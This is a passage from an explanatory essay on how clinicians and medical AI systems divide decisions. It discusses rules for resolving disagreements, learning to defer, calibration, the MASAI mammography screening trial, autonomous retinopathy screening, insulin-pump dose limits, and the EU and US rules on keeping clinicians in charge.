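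Clinicians have the strongest case for overruling a model when they have information that it lacks. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in cancer care, describes studies in which tumor boards, the groups of specialists who plan a patient's treatment, rejected AI advice that followed the guidelines. The boards had good reasons, such as another illness, side effects from earlier treatment or the patient's wishes, and nobody had given the AI this information. The clinician also has to answer to the patient for the decision.

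Laws and guidelines require that clinicians be able to overrule a system, but Pozzi and colleagues complain that these rules do not specify when clinicians should do so. A doctor who dislikes algorithms could then reject a reliable one. Their example of the danger is a 2015 accident at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where a person overruled a rollercoaster's computerized safety system and five people were seriously injured. They admit that the example is not medical and that there is little research on patients harmed because someone rejected a correct output. In the ear experiment, 71 of the 104 rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis, which gives some idea of the risk, although the AI may also have been wrong in some of those cases.

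A doctor who can overrule a model may hesitate to do so. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the output could lead to needless and harmful care. Rejecting it means documenting and justifying the decision not to take a biopsy, reassuring the patient, and risking harm to the patient if the tool is right.

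Kempt and Nagel propose the third rule, which they call the "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes a diagnosis first and then consults the system. If the diagnoses match, the doctor goes ahead. If they conflict, a second physician has to give an opinion. The two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which the system cannot do. Grote and Berens cite research by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that supports such conversations by showing that people are bad at judging their own arguments but good at finding faults in other people's.

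The rule also saves work, because only the disputed cases need a second physician. The clinician and the model disagree in 27 of the hundred invented yes-or-no cases from the discussion of complementarity. The table shows what happens if the second physician's errors are unrelated to the first's.

| What settles a disagreement | Right in the 27 disagreements | Right in all 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
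| The clinician's first answer | 6 | 75 |
| The model's answer | 21 | 90 |
| A second physician who is right 75% of the time | about 20 | about 89 |
| A specialist who is right 90% of the time | about 24 | about 93 |

Adding a second physician is much better than relying on the clinician alone, but the rule outperforms the model only if that physician is right in more than 21 of the 27 cases, or 78%. This is hard, because the first doctor was wrong in 21 of them and a second may well find them difficult too. The rule therefore works best if the dispute goes to someone better at the task than the first doctor, which an available colleague may not be.

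Kempt and Nagel think that a doctor bears a burden of proof when the system disagrees, but needs no further justification when it agrees. Jongsma and Sand reply in *Agree to disagree* that the burden is the same either way. Pozzi and colleagues add that, without knowing in advance who is right, nobody has grounds for treating agreement differently. This goes too far, because in the hundred cases the clinician and the model agree on 73 and are right in 69 of those, or about 95%. A hospital with few specialists should therefore have them review the disputed cases first. But the other four agreements are false confirmations, which the rule of disagreement never sends for review. A hospital could find some of them only by having a specialist review a sample of the agreements.

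The rule also depends on the doctor making a diagnosis first. In a short account of their paper, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), the two ethicists foresee that doctors may wait for the machine's output and fit their own diagnosis to it, so that no dispute arises. They suggest a system that gives no output until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

### A small clot in the lung

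Pozzi and colleagues test all three rules on an invented case they drafted with the help of clinical experts. A 75-year-old comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung.

Untreated clots in the lung can kill up to 30% of patients. The standard treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing but makes bleeding more likely. Clots as small as this one may not always need treatment, especially in someone prone to bleeding. The evidence is mixed, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

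The hospital has used a system called PE-TER for more than five years, and the system's recommendations are about as good as those of clinicians. The patient seems stable and, after bad experiences with anticoagulants, is worried about bleeding. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

A doctor who defers to PE-TER gives the full dose, although she has seen how stable the patient is and heard about the worry, and PE-TER lacks both facts. This is a fair objection to Grote and Berens's version of deference. It matters less to Bjerring and Busch, because their argument applies only to systems that outperform the clinician, and PE-TER does not. But the case shows a problem with extending their argument to treatment. A biopsy can show whether a diagnosis was right, but nobody can see how this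 patient would have fared on the other plan, so it is much harder to establish that a system is better at choosing treatments.

If Dr. Parker overrules PE-TER, she monitors the patient, and the system's recommendation contributes nothing. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the recommendation might instead have prompted her to reconsider and choose a short course of anticoagulant, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than a full course. They doubt that the overruling approach allows for this. A doctor with the final say can still choose a short course, but the approach gives her no reason to reconsider.

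Pozzi and colleagues raise two objections to Dr. Parker asking a colleague for a second opinion. The first is that finding a colleague takes time, and treatment for a lung clot works only if it starts promptly. This would be decisive for a patient with a massive clot, but Dr. Parker's own plan is to wait and watch, and if that plan is reasonable, a short telephone call can hardly be dangerous. The second objection is stronger. The colleague may recommend a third plan, such as a drug that dissolves clots, and Dr. Parker would still have no way to choose among them. If the colleague agrees with Dr. Parker, two opinions favor the same plan, but neither doctor has found out why PE-TER's recommendation differed.

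### What the dispute is about

None of the three rules requires anyone to ask why the two plans differ. Pozzi and colleagues think this question should come first because the answer affects what to do. In their view, the dispute may be about the evidence, how to weigh the risks, or values.

If PE-TER based its recommendation mainly on the scan, the dispute may be about evidence. Dr. Parker could enter the earlier bleeding and the kidney disease and run the system again. She would only be adding true facts that it lacked, not altering its settings until the output suits her. If the recommendation changes, the dispute is over. Otherwise, she has learned that the missing facts did not cause it.

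Dr. Parker and PE-TER might also agree on all the facts but weigh the dangers differently. Suppose both expect the following results for every 1,000 patients like this one (the numbers are invented). The last three columns show the total harm, counting each major bleed as 1 and each serious clot as 1, 2 or 5.

| Plan | Serious clots | Major bleeds | Harm if a clot counts 1 | Harm if a clot counts 2 | Harm if a clot counts 5 |
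|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 30 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 170 |
| Short course | 16 | 28 | 44 | 60 | 108 |
| Full dose | 10 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 100 |

Monitoring is better than the full dose if a clot is as bad as a bleed, but the full dose is better if a clot is twice as bad. The doctor and the system could therefore make identical forecasts and recommend opposite plans, one to avoid a bleed and the other to avoid a clot. In both cases, the short course is better than either plan.

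The short course comes out best because of its rates of clots and bleeds, and a middle course won't always do so. If it led to 22 clots and 40 bleeds per 1,000 patients, the patient would take on much of the drug's risk for little of its protection. Its total harm would be 62 if a clot counted the same as a bleed and 84 if it counted twice as much, which is worse than both of the other plans. Pozzi and colleagues are right that doctors should consider middle courses, but a middle course needs its own evidence, like any other treatment.

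How many bleeds are worth accepting to prevent one clot is a question of value, and the patient is the best person to answer it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a 2026 legal article, warns that patients cannot fairly be asked to judge between a doctor and an AI system when they are not equipped to assess either. That is a good reason to keep patients out of a dispute about what a scan shows, but Dr. Parker would be asking which harm her patient would rather risk, not whom to believe. Someone who has already bled badly may have a firm opinion about that.

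It is less clear whether Dr. Parker should mention PE-TER. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, a post about a discussion at Oxford, Pozzi and Jongsma ask whether patients should hear about such disagreements and leave the question open. At a minimum, the patient needs to know that a full dose is a reasonable alternative to monitoring, and Dr. Parker can explain that without describing how PE-TER came to recommend it.

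Pozzi and colleagues also want clinicians to stop treating agreement as proof, which seems to be a common habit. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of clinicians making decisions such as whether to give a patient fluids, the most common form of agreement was the AI's information matching an assessment or plan the clinician already had. One clinician described the effect as "a little reassurance". Such a match is weak evidence that the clinician is right if the AI worked from that clinician's own notes.

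Their most radical proposal is to stop looking for a single authority, since both sides may be partly right and disagreement may be a useful sign of real uncertainty. Some evidence supports this. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, an article in the physician-written newsletter Sensible Medicine, discusses a study of common acute complaints in which physicians' and an AI's recommendations differed in 199 cases. In 88 of them, neither recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful, so it mattered little who was right. In the other 111, at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful, and the worse one came from the physician 71 times and from the AI 40 times. The proposal suits the first group much better than the second.

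Pozzi and colleagues object to authority in Keren's sense, in which an authority's word gives people a reason to disregard their other evidence. A doctor can reject this kind of authority and still give one source much more weight than another on a factual question, such as whether a scan shows a clot. Pozzi and colleagues accept that some outputs can stand alone, such as those of programs that detect diabetic eye disease, but regard these as exceptions.

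### On a busy ward

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for all disagreements would be undesirable. They list things a clinician might do, such as reconsidering or adjusting the diagnosis, gathering more evidence, repeating a test, delaying treatment, changing the dose or referring the patient to another specialist. These options are all sensible, but they are unranked, and a doctor with five patients waiting needs to know which to try first.

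Some disputes have an obvious first step. Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The doctor suspects the gut and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the hospital's system flags a high probability of a heart problem and recommends immediate admission. A needless admission takes up a bed for a night, but sending home someone with a failing heart could be fatal, and an ECG and blood tests may soon help settle the question. So the doctor should keep the patient in hospital for now, even if she thinks her own diagnosis is more likely.

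A ward could turn such reasoning into a few defaults without writing a protocol for every case. If a quick and safe test can settle the dispute, staff run the test. If one plan is easy to reverse and the other is not, they start with the reversible one. The second default would favor monitoring Dr. Parker's patient, provided the patient is stable and someone really is watching, because Dr. Parker can start an anticoagulant tomorrow but cannot undo a bleed.

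Teachers have begun to design procedures too. *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (2026) proposes four stages for students whose reasoning conflicts with an AI's output: surface the conflict, explore it, evaluate it and decide. The stages give students an order to follow and would probably make a good exercise, but students still have to know how to decide when they reach the last one.

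A more serious objection is that "it depends" can protect whatever the clinician thought first. A doctor can nearly always find some reason at the bedside to overrule the model, though seldom one as good as a broken leg. If doctors trust a system only when it matches their opinion, it cannot correct them, and many clinicians already lean this way. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study about a planned heart disease tool, cardiologists said they would trust or rely on the system if it confirmed their own view.

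Pozzi and colleagues gave Dr. Parker good reasons, so her case does not test this objection. She is experienced, the patient is stable, the guidelines allow her plan, and the system may have had little more than a scan. A less careful doctor could give the same account of what he had seen at the bedside, and nothing in their proposal would show that he was wrong.

A hospital could guard against this by asking doctors who depart from the system's recommendation to record in a sentence which fact, risk or patient preference was the reason. It could later check how those patients fared to learn which reasons were reliable. If patients whose doctors thought they "looked well" kept coming back with larger clots, the doctors would know to give that impression less weight.

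The same records could reveal the system's tendencies. In the aneurysm study, ChatGPT recommended intervention more often than the specialist team under all four wordings of the cases. A hospital that knew of such a tendency would be less surprised when ChatGPT recommended an operation and a surgeon preferred to wait, and could give that disagreement less weight. It would first have to establish that ChatGPT recommended intervention too often, because the records might equally show that the surgeons were waiting too long.

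## Dividing the work: who goes first and who takes which case

Dr. Parker and PE-TER could disagree only because both had assessed the same patient. A hospital that has both a doctor and a system assess each patient must decide which goes first, because the first assessment may influence the second. It could instead give each case to only one of them, which avoids most disagreements but requires a rule for who takes which case.

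### Who answers first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders, AI first and physician first, on 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases, which Goh and colleagues had also used in 2024. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case independently, then produce a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The physician could then question it.

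In the doctor-first group, 43 physicians answered each case using ordinary resources such as Google or PubMed (a database of medical papers). They then pasted the case and their answers into the GPT-4 system, read its analysis, and kept or changed what they had written. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the system's analysis before writing their own answers.

The AI-first group scored 85% and the doctor-first group 82%, against 75% for physicians using ordinary resources. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%, and did not differ significantly from the AI-first or doctor-first group. Graders scored only 30 of its answers, though, so the comparison could easily miss a gap of a few points. The trial was also too small to detect a three-point difference between the AI-first and doctor-first groups.

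The 75% is the doctor-first group's own score before consulting GPT-4, so the group's seven-point gain includes any gain from simply looking at the case again. That could be a lot, judging by the rheumatology trial, where ordinary search tools helped physicians about as much as Prof. Valmed did. The AI-first group's ten-point advantage does not have this problem, since those physicians answered only once. But it compares two different groups of people, and the researchers randomized whole sessions of up to five physicians, which makes a chance imbalance more likely.

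Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the way they had tailored GPT-4, since physicians in an earlier trial had gained almost nothing from the ordinary version on the same cases. Practice may also explain the difference, as about a third of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one. The new trial could not separate the two explanations because it had no group using the ordinary chatbot.

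The order did matter for the part of the score covering the final diagnosis and next steps, where the AI-first group did 8.9 points better. In the doctor-first group, consulting GPT-4 raised this part of the score in 52 of 146 cases and lowered it in 12. Nearly all the physicians said its recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses, presumably including some whose answers had got worse.

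### Anchoring in both directions

Everett and colleagues suspect that physicians in the AI-first group anchored on GPT-4's opinion. They also found that GPT-4's output shifted towards the physician's opinion. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared on GPT-4's list of five in 48% of doctor-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

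GPT-4 had instructions to disregard the physician's answers, but they were in its input, and its supposedly independent list often repeated them. Such a list is a poor second opinion. The overlap arose because the physician answered first, so a physician who took it as confirmation would be committing correlation neglect, the error of treating related answers as independent evidence.

The 3% figure is harder to interpret. If physicians who saw GPT-4's list first had simply copied from it, all three of their diagnoses should usually have been on it. Taken at face value, the figure means that nearly every physician in that group added at least one diagnosis that wasn't on the list. Their higher scores suggest that they also picked up good ideas from it.

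Software could easily prevent GPT-4 from anchoring on the physician's answers by running the model on the case alone and storing the result before adding those answers. Preventing the physician from anchoring on the model requires hiding its result until the physician has committed to a diagnosis, as Kempt and Nagel suggested. Whether that is worth doing depends on how good the model is. Anchoring on a model that scores 87% will help a physician who scores 75% more often than it hurts. But a hospital that wants to use each opinion to check the other should keep them separate, even if the average score falls by a few points.

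### The case for separate roles

In both groups, a physician spent more than ten minutes on each case, so neither order would save a hospital much work. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol think radiology should mostly stop having humans and AI do the same job. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, summarizes their editorial. The editorial starts from the problem that clinicians rely on AI too little or too much, which Rajpurkar describes as being "stuck between distrust and dependence". He does not think complete automation is the best answer either.

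Rajpurkar and colleagues propose three ways of dividing the work. The AI can start, for example by assembling the patient's history from the records, and leave the images to the radiologist. The radiologist can start by interpreting the images, and the AI can then draft the report and suggest follow-up. Or the department can allocate cases, so that the AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest. A department could switch between these arrangements, and Rajpurkar expects the best results from choosing the one that suits the moment.

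The argument is strongest where the AI and the clinician do different tasks. A radiologist who receives a summary of the patient's history has no rival diagnosis to weigh. But one of the editorial's examples is a trauma center where AI reviews chest X-rays overnight before a radiologist interprets them, so the radiologist is again reading a scan that already has the AI's interpretation. The same would be true in the future that Topol (2026) describes in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, where AI writes full reports on scans and physicians review them. Those physicians would have to find the errors in a fluent draft, a task that clinicians did badly in the experiments on explanations.

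*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a more precise version of case allocation that Rajpurkar has also proposed. The AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they were unsure. He bases this on a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI had a higher AUC than 78% of them, yet seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average. It helped when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure.

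This evidence shows that assistance often helps less than hoped, but it does not establish that separation works better. Rajpurkar and Topol accept this and call for pilot programs that measure accuracy, workload and patient outcomes. Separation also moves the difficult judgement earlier, because someone has to decide which scans the AI should get instead of whether to believe it about a particular scan.

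### A rule for handing over

A hand-over rule makes that decision. The usual version compares how likely the model and the clinician each are to be wrong about a case, and hands the case to the clinician if

model's chance of error > clinician's chance of error + *c*.

Here *c* is the smallest reduction in errors that would justify using the clinician's time. It belongs on the clinician's side because only cases sent to the clinician use that time. Suppose a department sets *c* at five percentage points (all the numbers are invented).

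| Chest X-ray | Model's chance of error | Clinician's chance of error | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs | 1% | 2% | Model |
| Faint shadow near a rib | 12% | 9% | Model |
| Shadow partly behind the heart | 30% | 10% | Clinician |
| Blurred image with old scarring | 45% | 48% | Model |

The clinician reads the faint shadow better than the model does, but not by enough to be worth the time. On the blurred image, the model is close to guessing and the clinician is no better, so handing the case over gains nothing. A rule that sent the clinician every case the model was unsure of would still send the blurred image. In practice the department should take another picture, but the rule doesn't include that option unless someone adds it.

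Nobody can look up these chances of error for a new patient, so researchers train a program to estimate them, a method called learning to defer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard technique. A model that chooses between diagnoses gets one extra option, "hand over". Each training example contains a patient's data, the true diagnosis and the clinician's diagnosis. Training increases the score of the true diagnosis and, if the clinician was right, also the score of "hand over".

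Suppose the training data contain 100 patients whose X-rays look much like the new one. Of these, 70 had pneumonia and 30 had heart failure, and the clinician diagnosed 80 correctly. In effect, pneumonia gets 70 points, heart failure 30 and "hand over" 80. The model's scores settle at each option's share of the 180 points, which is 39%, 17% and 44% respectively. "Hand over" has the largest share, so the case goes to the clinician. This happens whenever the clinician is right more often than the model's best guess would be (here, 80% against 70%), which is the hand-over rule with *c* at zero.

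The method needs a clinician's unaided diagnosis for every training patient, which hospitals seldom have, so most researchers have simulated the clinicians. Some studies have used clinicians' past readings instead. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that its hand-over system, CoDoC, reduced false positives by 25% on a large set of British mammograms. The test, which it described as hypothetical, did not affect any patient's care.

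A hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot retrain it, but it can train a separate program, called a router, that only decides who handles each case. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested this with real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, each checked for 14 findings such as an enlarged heart. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI assistance 92.3%. A router that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better than the AI alone, at 92.0%. When the router could also choose a radiologist with the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and radiologists handled 38% of the decisions.

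That is a large gain from three options that were almost equally accurate on average, which suggests that they were good at different things. The router did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, so it had mostly learned which findings to give to whom. A department could write such a rule on a card. But the rule would send the same findings to a radiologist on every X-ray, so a radiologist could still have to open every image even though only 38% of the decisions go to one.

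The data also limit how far the result applies to an actual department. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their readings into one imaginary radiologist. They found a similar advantage on two larger sets of X-rays, but had to simulate the assisted readings.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

A hand-over rule needs accurate estimates of who is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on a certain type of scan but is right only 80% of the time, while a clinician is right 88% of the time. A rule that compares 95% with 88% will leave those scans to the model, and eight more patients in every hundred will get a wrong answer than if the clinician had read them. If the model is underconfident, clinicians spend time on cases it would have got right.

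Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found such errors in models that detect 25 conditions in intensive care patients from their records and chest X-rays. These models used a simpler rule, handing over the cases in which they had the least confidence. Handing over more cases should make a model more accurate on those it keeps. The best standard model had an AUC of 0.739 on all patients, but its AUC averaged only 0.705 as the researchers varied how many cases it handed over. It often gave low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to wrong ones, especially for rarer conditions. Its average calibration looked good because averaging hid large errors on particular conditions.

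One simple repair, rescaling all the model's confidence figures by the same method, left the 0.705 unchanged. Another, giving more weight to patients with rare conditions during training, raised it only to 0.764 and made average calibration worse. A hospital that chose between these versions by average calibration would pick the worse one for handing over cases.

Some of the problem would remain even if the model were perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 900 patients a 4% chance of a rare infection, and 36 of them have it, exactly as predicted. If the model classifies all 900 as uninfected, its chance of error on each is only 4%, so a rule based on that chance leaves them all to the model, and no clinician looks for the infection in those 36. The rule should weigh harm instead of counting errors, as in deciding when to treat. If missing one infection is as bad as 30 unnecessary reviews,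 then leaving a patient to the model has an expected harm of 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 reviews. That is more than the one review it would take to check, so all 900 should go to a clinician. A router trained only for accuracy in effect treats a missed infection as no worse than one unnecessary review.

The estimate of the clinician's accuracy can also be wrong. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was about 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. A fixed rule would keep sending cases to a tired radiologist at the same rate as in the early morning. They built a system that tracks whether the clinician was right on recent cases and hands over fewer when the clinician's accuracy drops. It did better than the fixed rule in their tests, where the clinicians were simulated. On a real ward, the system would often lack recent results to track,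 because the biopsy that shows whether a reading was right may come back two weeks later.

The rule also changes which cases clinicians see. A radiologist's past error rate comes from a mixture of easy and hard scans. Once the model takes the easy ones, the radiologist is left with hard scans, among which disease is much more common, and may read them more suspiciously or more slowly. The old error rate then no longer describes the radiologist's work, so the department has to measure it again after the rule takes effect.

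### Mammograms in Sweden

The largest trial of dividing the work is MASAI, which randomly assigned about 105,900 women at four Swedish breast screening centers to AI-supported or standard screening. In European programs, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In MASAI, an AI system, Transpara, gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers screening found in each group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports two years of follow-up to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

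| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 44% drop in readings follows almost automatically from giving most women one reader instead of two. More importantly, screening did not appear to suffer. The trial's main test was whether the rate of interval cancers would be more than 20% higher with AI support. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its criterion, but it did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

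The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because most of the extra cancers found with AI would not have shown themselves within two years. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Many of the extra cancers may be dangerous ones caught early, which is the purpose of screening, while others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Screening with AI found more of the aggressive triple-negative type (16 against 6) and no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which suggests earlier detection of dangerous cancers. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade (100 against 67), which suggests some overdiagnosis. Sánchez (2026) notes in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or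 deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI also combined the two designs. The scores determined how many radiologists read an examination, but at least one radiologist judged every image. Transpara marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 or more, and the radiologists were told to turn these marks on only at the end of their reading, which kept the marks from anchoring their first look. But they could see the risk score from the start, and Hernström and colleagues call its influence a "beneficial bias". The score acts as a pretest probability, so a radiologist should require stronger evidence to recall a woman from a low-risk group than from a high-risk one.

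The bias helps only if the score is right. When a cancer gets a low score, the only radiologist who reads the image already believes it is low-risk, and there is no second reader to disagree. In the trial, AI-supported screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. This hints that the problem could matter, though the difference could easily be chance. A screening program that adopts the method should monitor it.

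Transpara flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, from 655 women, and the instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues conclude that this shows why radiologists need the final decision. Recalling all 655 women would have added some 400 recalls to the 1,110, but whether the radiologists were right to dismiss those 400 women depends on how many later developed cancer.

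The MASAI trial compared two whole ways of working, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from the sorting, the marks or the visible scores. It also used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls few women. Programs elsewhere have reported similar gains. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings while the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, it was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither program assigned women to AI at random, so MASAI remains the best evidence.

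### Images that no clinician reads

Another option is to leave mammograms unread if the AI rates them low-risk. A prospective study in *Nature Medicine* did this with about two-thirds of examinations, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The program found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same. In MASAI, that share rose from 25.5% to 30.5%. Leaving mammograms unread saves more work than MASAI did, but nobody sees a cancer that the AI has rated low-risk until it causes symptoms or turns up at the next screening. Radiologists would have to read a random sample of the low-risk images to estimate how many cancers the AI misses. The law may also require them to read every mammogram.

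Autonomous screening is further along for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. People with diabetes need regular eye checks, and the damage is often treatable if found in time. Sánchez describes a trial of a deep learning system in 900 people with diabetes, in which no specialist reviewed the results at the point of care. The system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, which met the targets agreed in advance with the US FDA.

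If 100 of every 1,000 people tested had the disease (a hypothetical figure), eye specialists would examine about 171 people instead of all 1,000. The system would clear the other 829, about 13 of whom would have the disease.

In this one-sided hand-over, every flagged patient goes to a specialist and every cleared patient goes home. It suits retinopathy mostly because of the task and the setting, rather than the system's ability. The task is narrow, and a specialist can confirm each flag. The damage usually builds up slowly, so a patient whom the system wrongly clears has another chance at the next check, provided they come back. Without the system, many patients would have no check at all, and others would see a family doctor who is not an eye specialist.

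None of this applies to a condition that can kill within days. A system with the same sensitivity for heart attacks would send home 13 of every 100 patients who were having one, and for most of them next year's appointment would be too late to catch the error.

### Doses inside a fence

Another way to divide the work is by the kind of decision. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and must inject it or get it from a pump. Too little insulin damages the body over years, and too much can cause a seizure within hours. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin typically measures glucose every five minutes and a program adjusts the pump. That makes 288 decisions a day, too many for a clinician to review one by one.

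The clinician and the patient choose the settings of the insulin pump's program in advance, such as the usual background dose, how much insulin the patient needs for a given amount of carbohydrate, and limits on what the pump may deliver. The patient still reports meals to most of these systems. Every few months the clinician reviews the glucose record and changes the settings. Many of these programs use a fixed mathematical model of the body rather than machine learning, but the same arrangement would suit a program that had learned from data.

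Dose limits reduce the effect of an error even if nobody notices it. Suppose a faulty sensor reads far too high all night, and the program's formula gives a rate of 5 units of insulin an hour. With a limit of 2 units an hour, the patient gets 8 units over four hours instead of 20 (again, invented numbers). Eight units may still be dangerous for a small child, so these systems need alarms and a way to switch to a preset dose when the readings become unreliable.

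If the program can deliver at most 1 unit of insulin an hour, a faulty sensor does less harm, but the program can do little about high blood sugar on an ordinary evening when the patient has eaten a large meal and forgotten to enter it. The clinician has to weigh the risk of a rare but dangerous low against many hours of high blood sugar. A patient who lives alone and sleeps through alarms may want a lower limit than one whose partner would wake up.

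## The final say: keeping a clinician in charge of the decision

While a patient sleeps, her insulin pump's program raises her dose. No person approves the change, so the program has the final say. The patient can intervene by suspending the pump if an alarm wakes her. Her clinician, who chose the pump's limits, is answerable to her and will have to explain them at the next visit. If the sensor is faulty, a court may hold its manufacturer liable.

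Keeping a clinician in charge of a decision can mean any of four things. She has the final say if the decision takes effect only once she approves it. She can intervene if she is able to stop or reverse it. She is answerable if she owes the patient an account of it, and liable if a court can make her pay for the harm. She can be answerable for a decision she neither approved nor could have stopped, such as a dose that a pump gave while she was asleep. Hospitals usually try to secure all four by having a clinician review or approve what a system proposes, an arrangement called "clinician in the loop".

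### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act treats much of the AI in medical devices as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each output, however, and it leaves liability to other laws. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

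American law regulates decision-support software partly by whether a doctor can check it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that gives doctors recommendations is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets several conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, and the doctor must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently rather than rely mainly on the program. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened its guidance on these conditions and no longer expects a program to offer several options when only one is clinically appropriate. Software that doesn't meet the conditions needs the FDA's permission, which may allow it to work without a doctor, as with some programs that detect diabetic eye disease.

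The American exemption assumes that a doctor who can read the reasons for a recommendation will notice the bad ones. The experiments on explanations gave little support for this assumption.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI goes further than either law, since its first principle is that people should remain in control of medical decisions. The American Medical Association also stresses AI's supporting role by calling it "augmented intelligence," and the American College of Physicians holds that AI should not replace physicians' decisions. Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This slightly overstates the legal position, but most hospitals understand the law this way.

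### An argument against required review

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an essay in the journal *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that such review may harm patients:

1. AI alone already matches or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: drawing out information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease.
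2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skills.
3. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
4. So having a clinician correct the AI's work on these tasks will probably make care worse.

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

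Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Baker-Butler is a research fellow. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. His father Vinod, a venture capitalist, was an early investor in OpenAI, as Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, and has invested in Curai. Both Khoslas stand to profit if the law lets AI treat patients alone. That is a reason to look closely at the studies behind the argument, though it does not make the argument wrong. The AMA represents doctors, whose work is at stake, so its reply deserves the same scrutiny.

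### Simulated patients and measured steps

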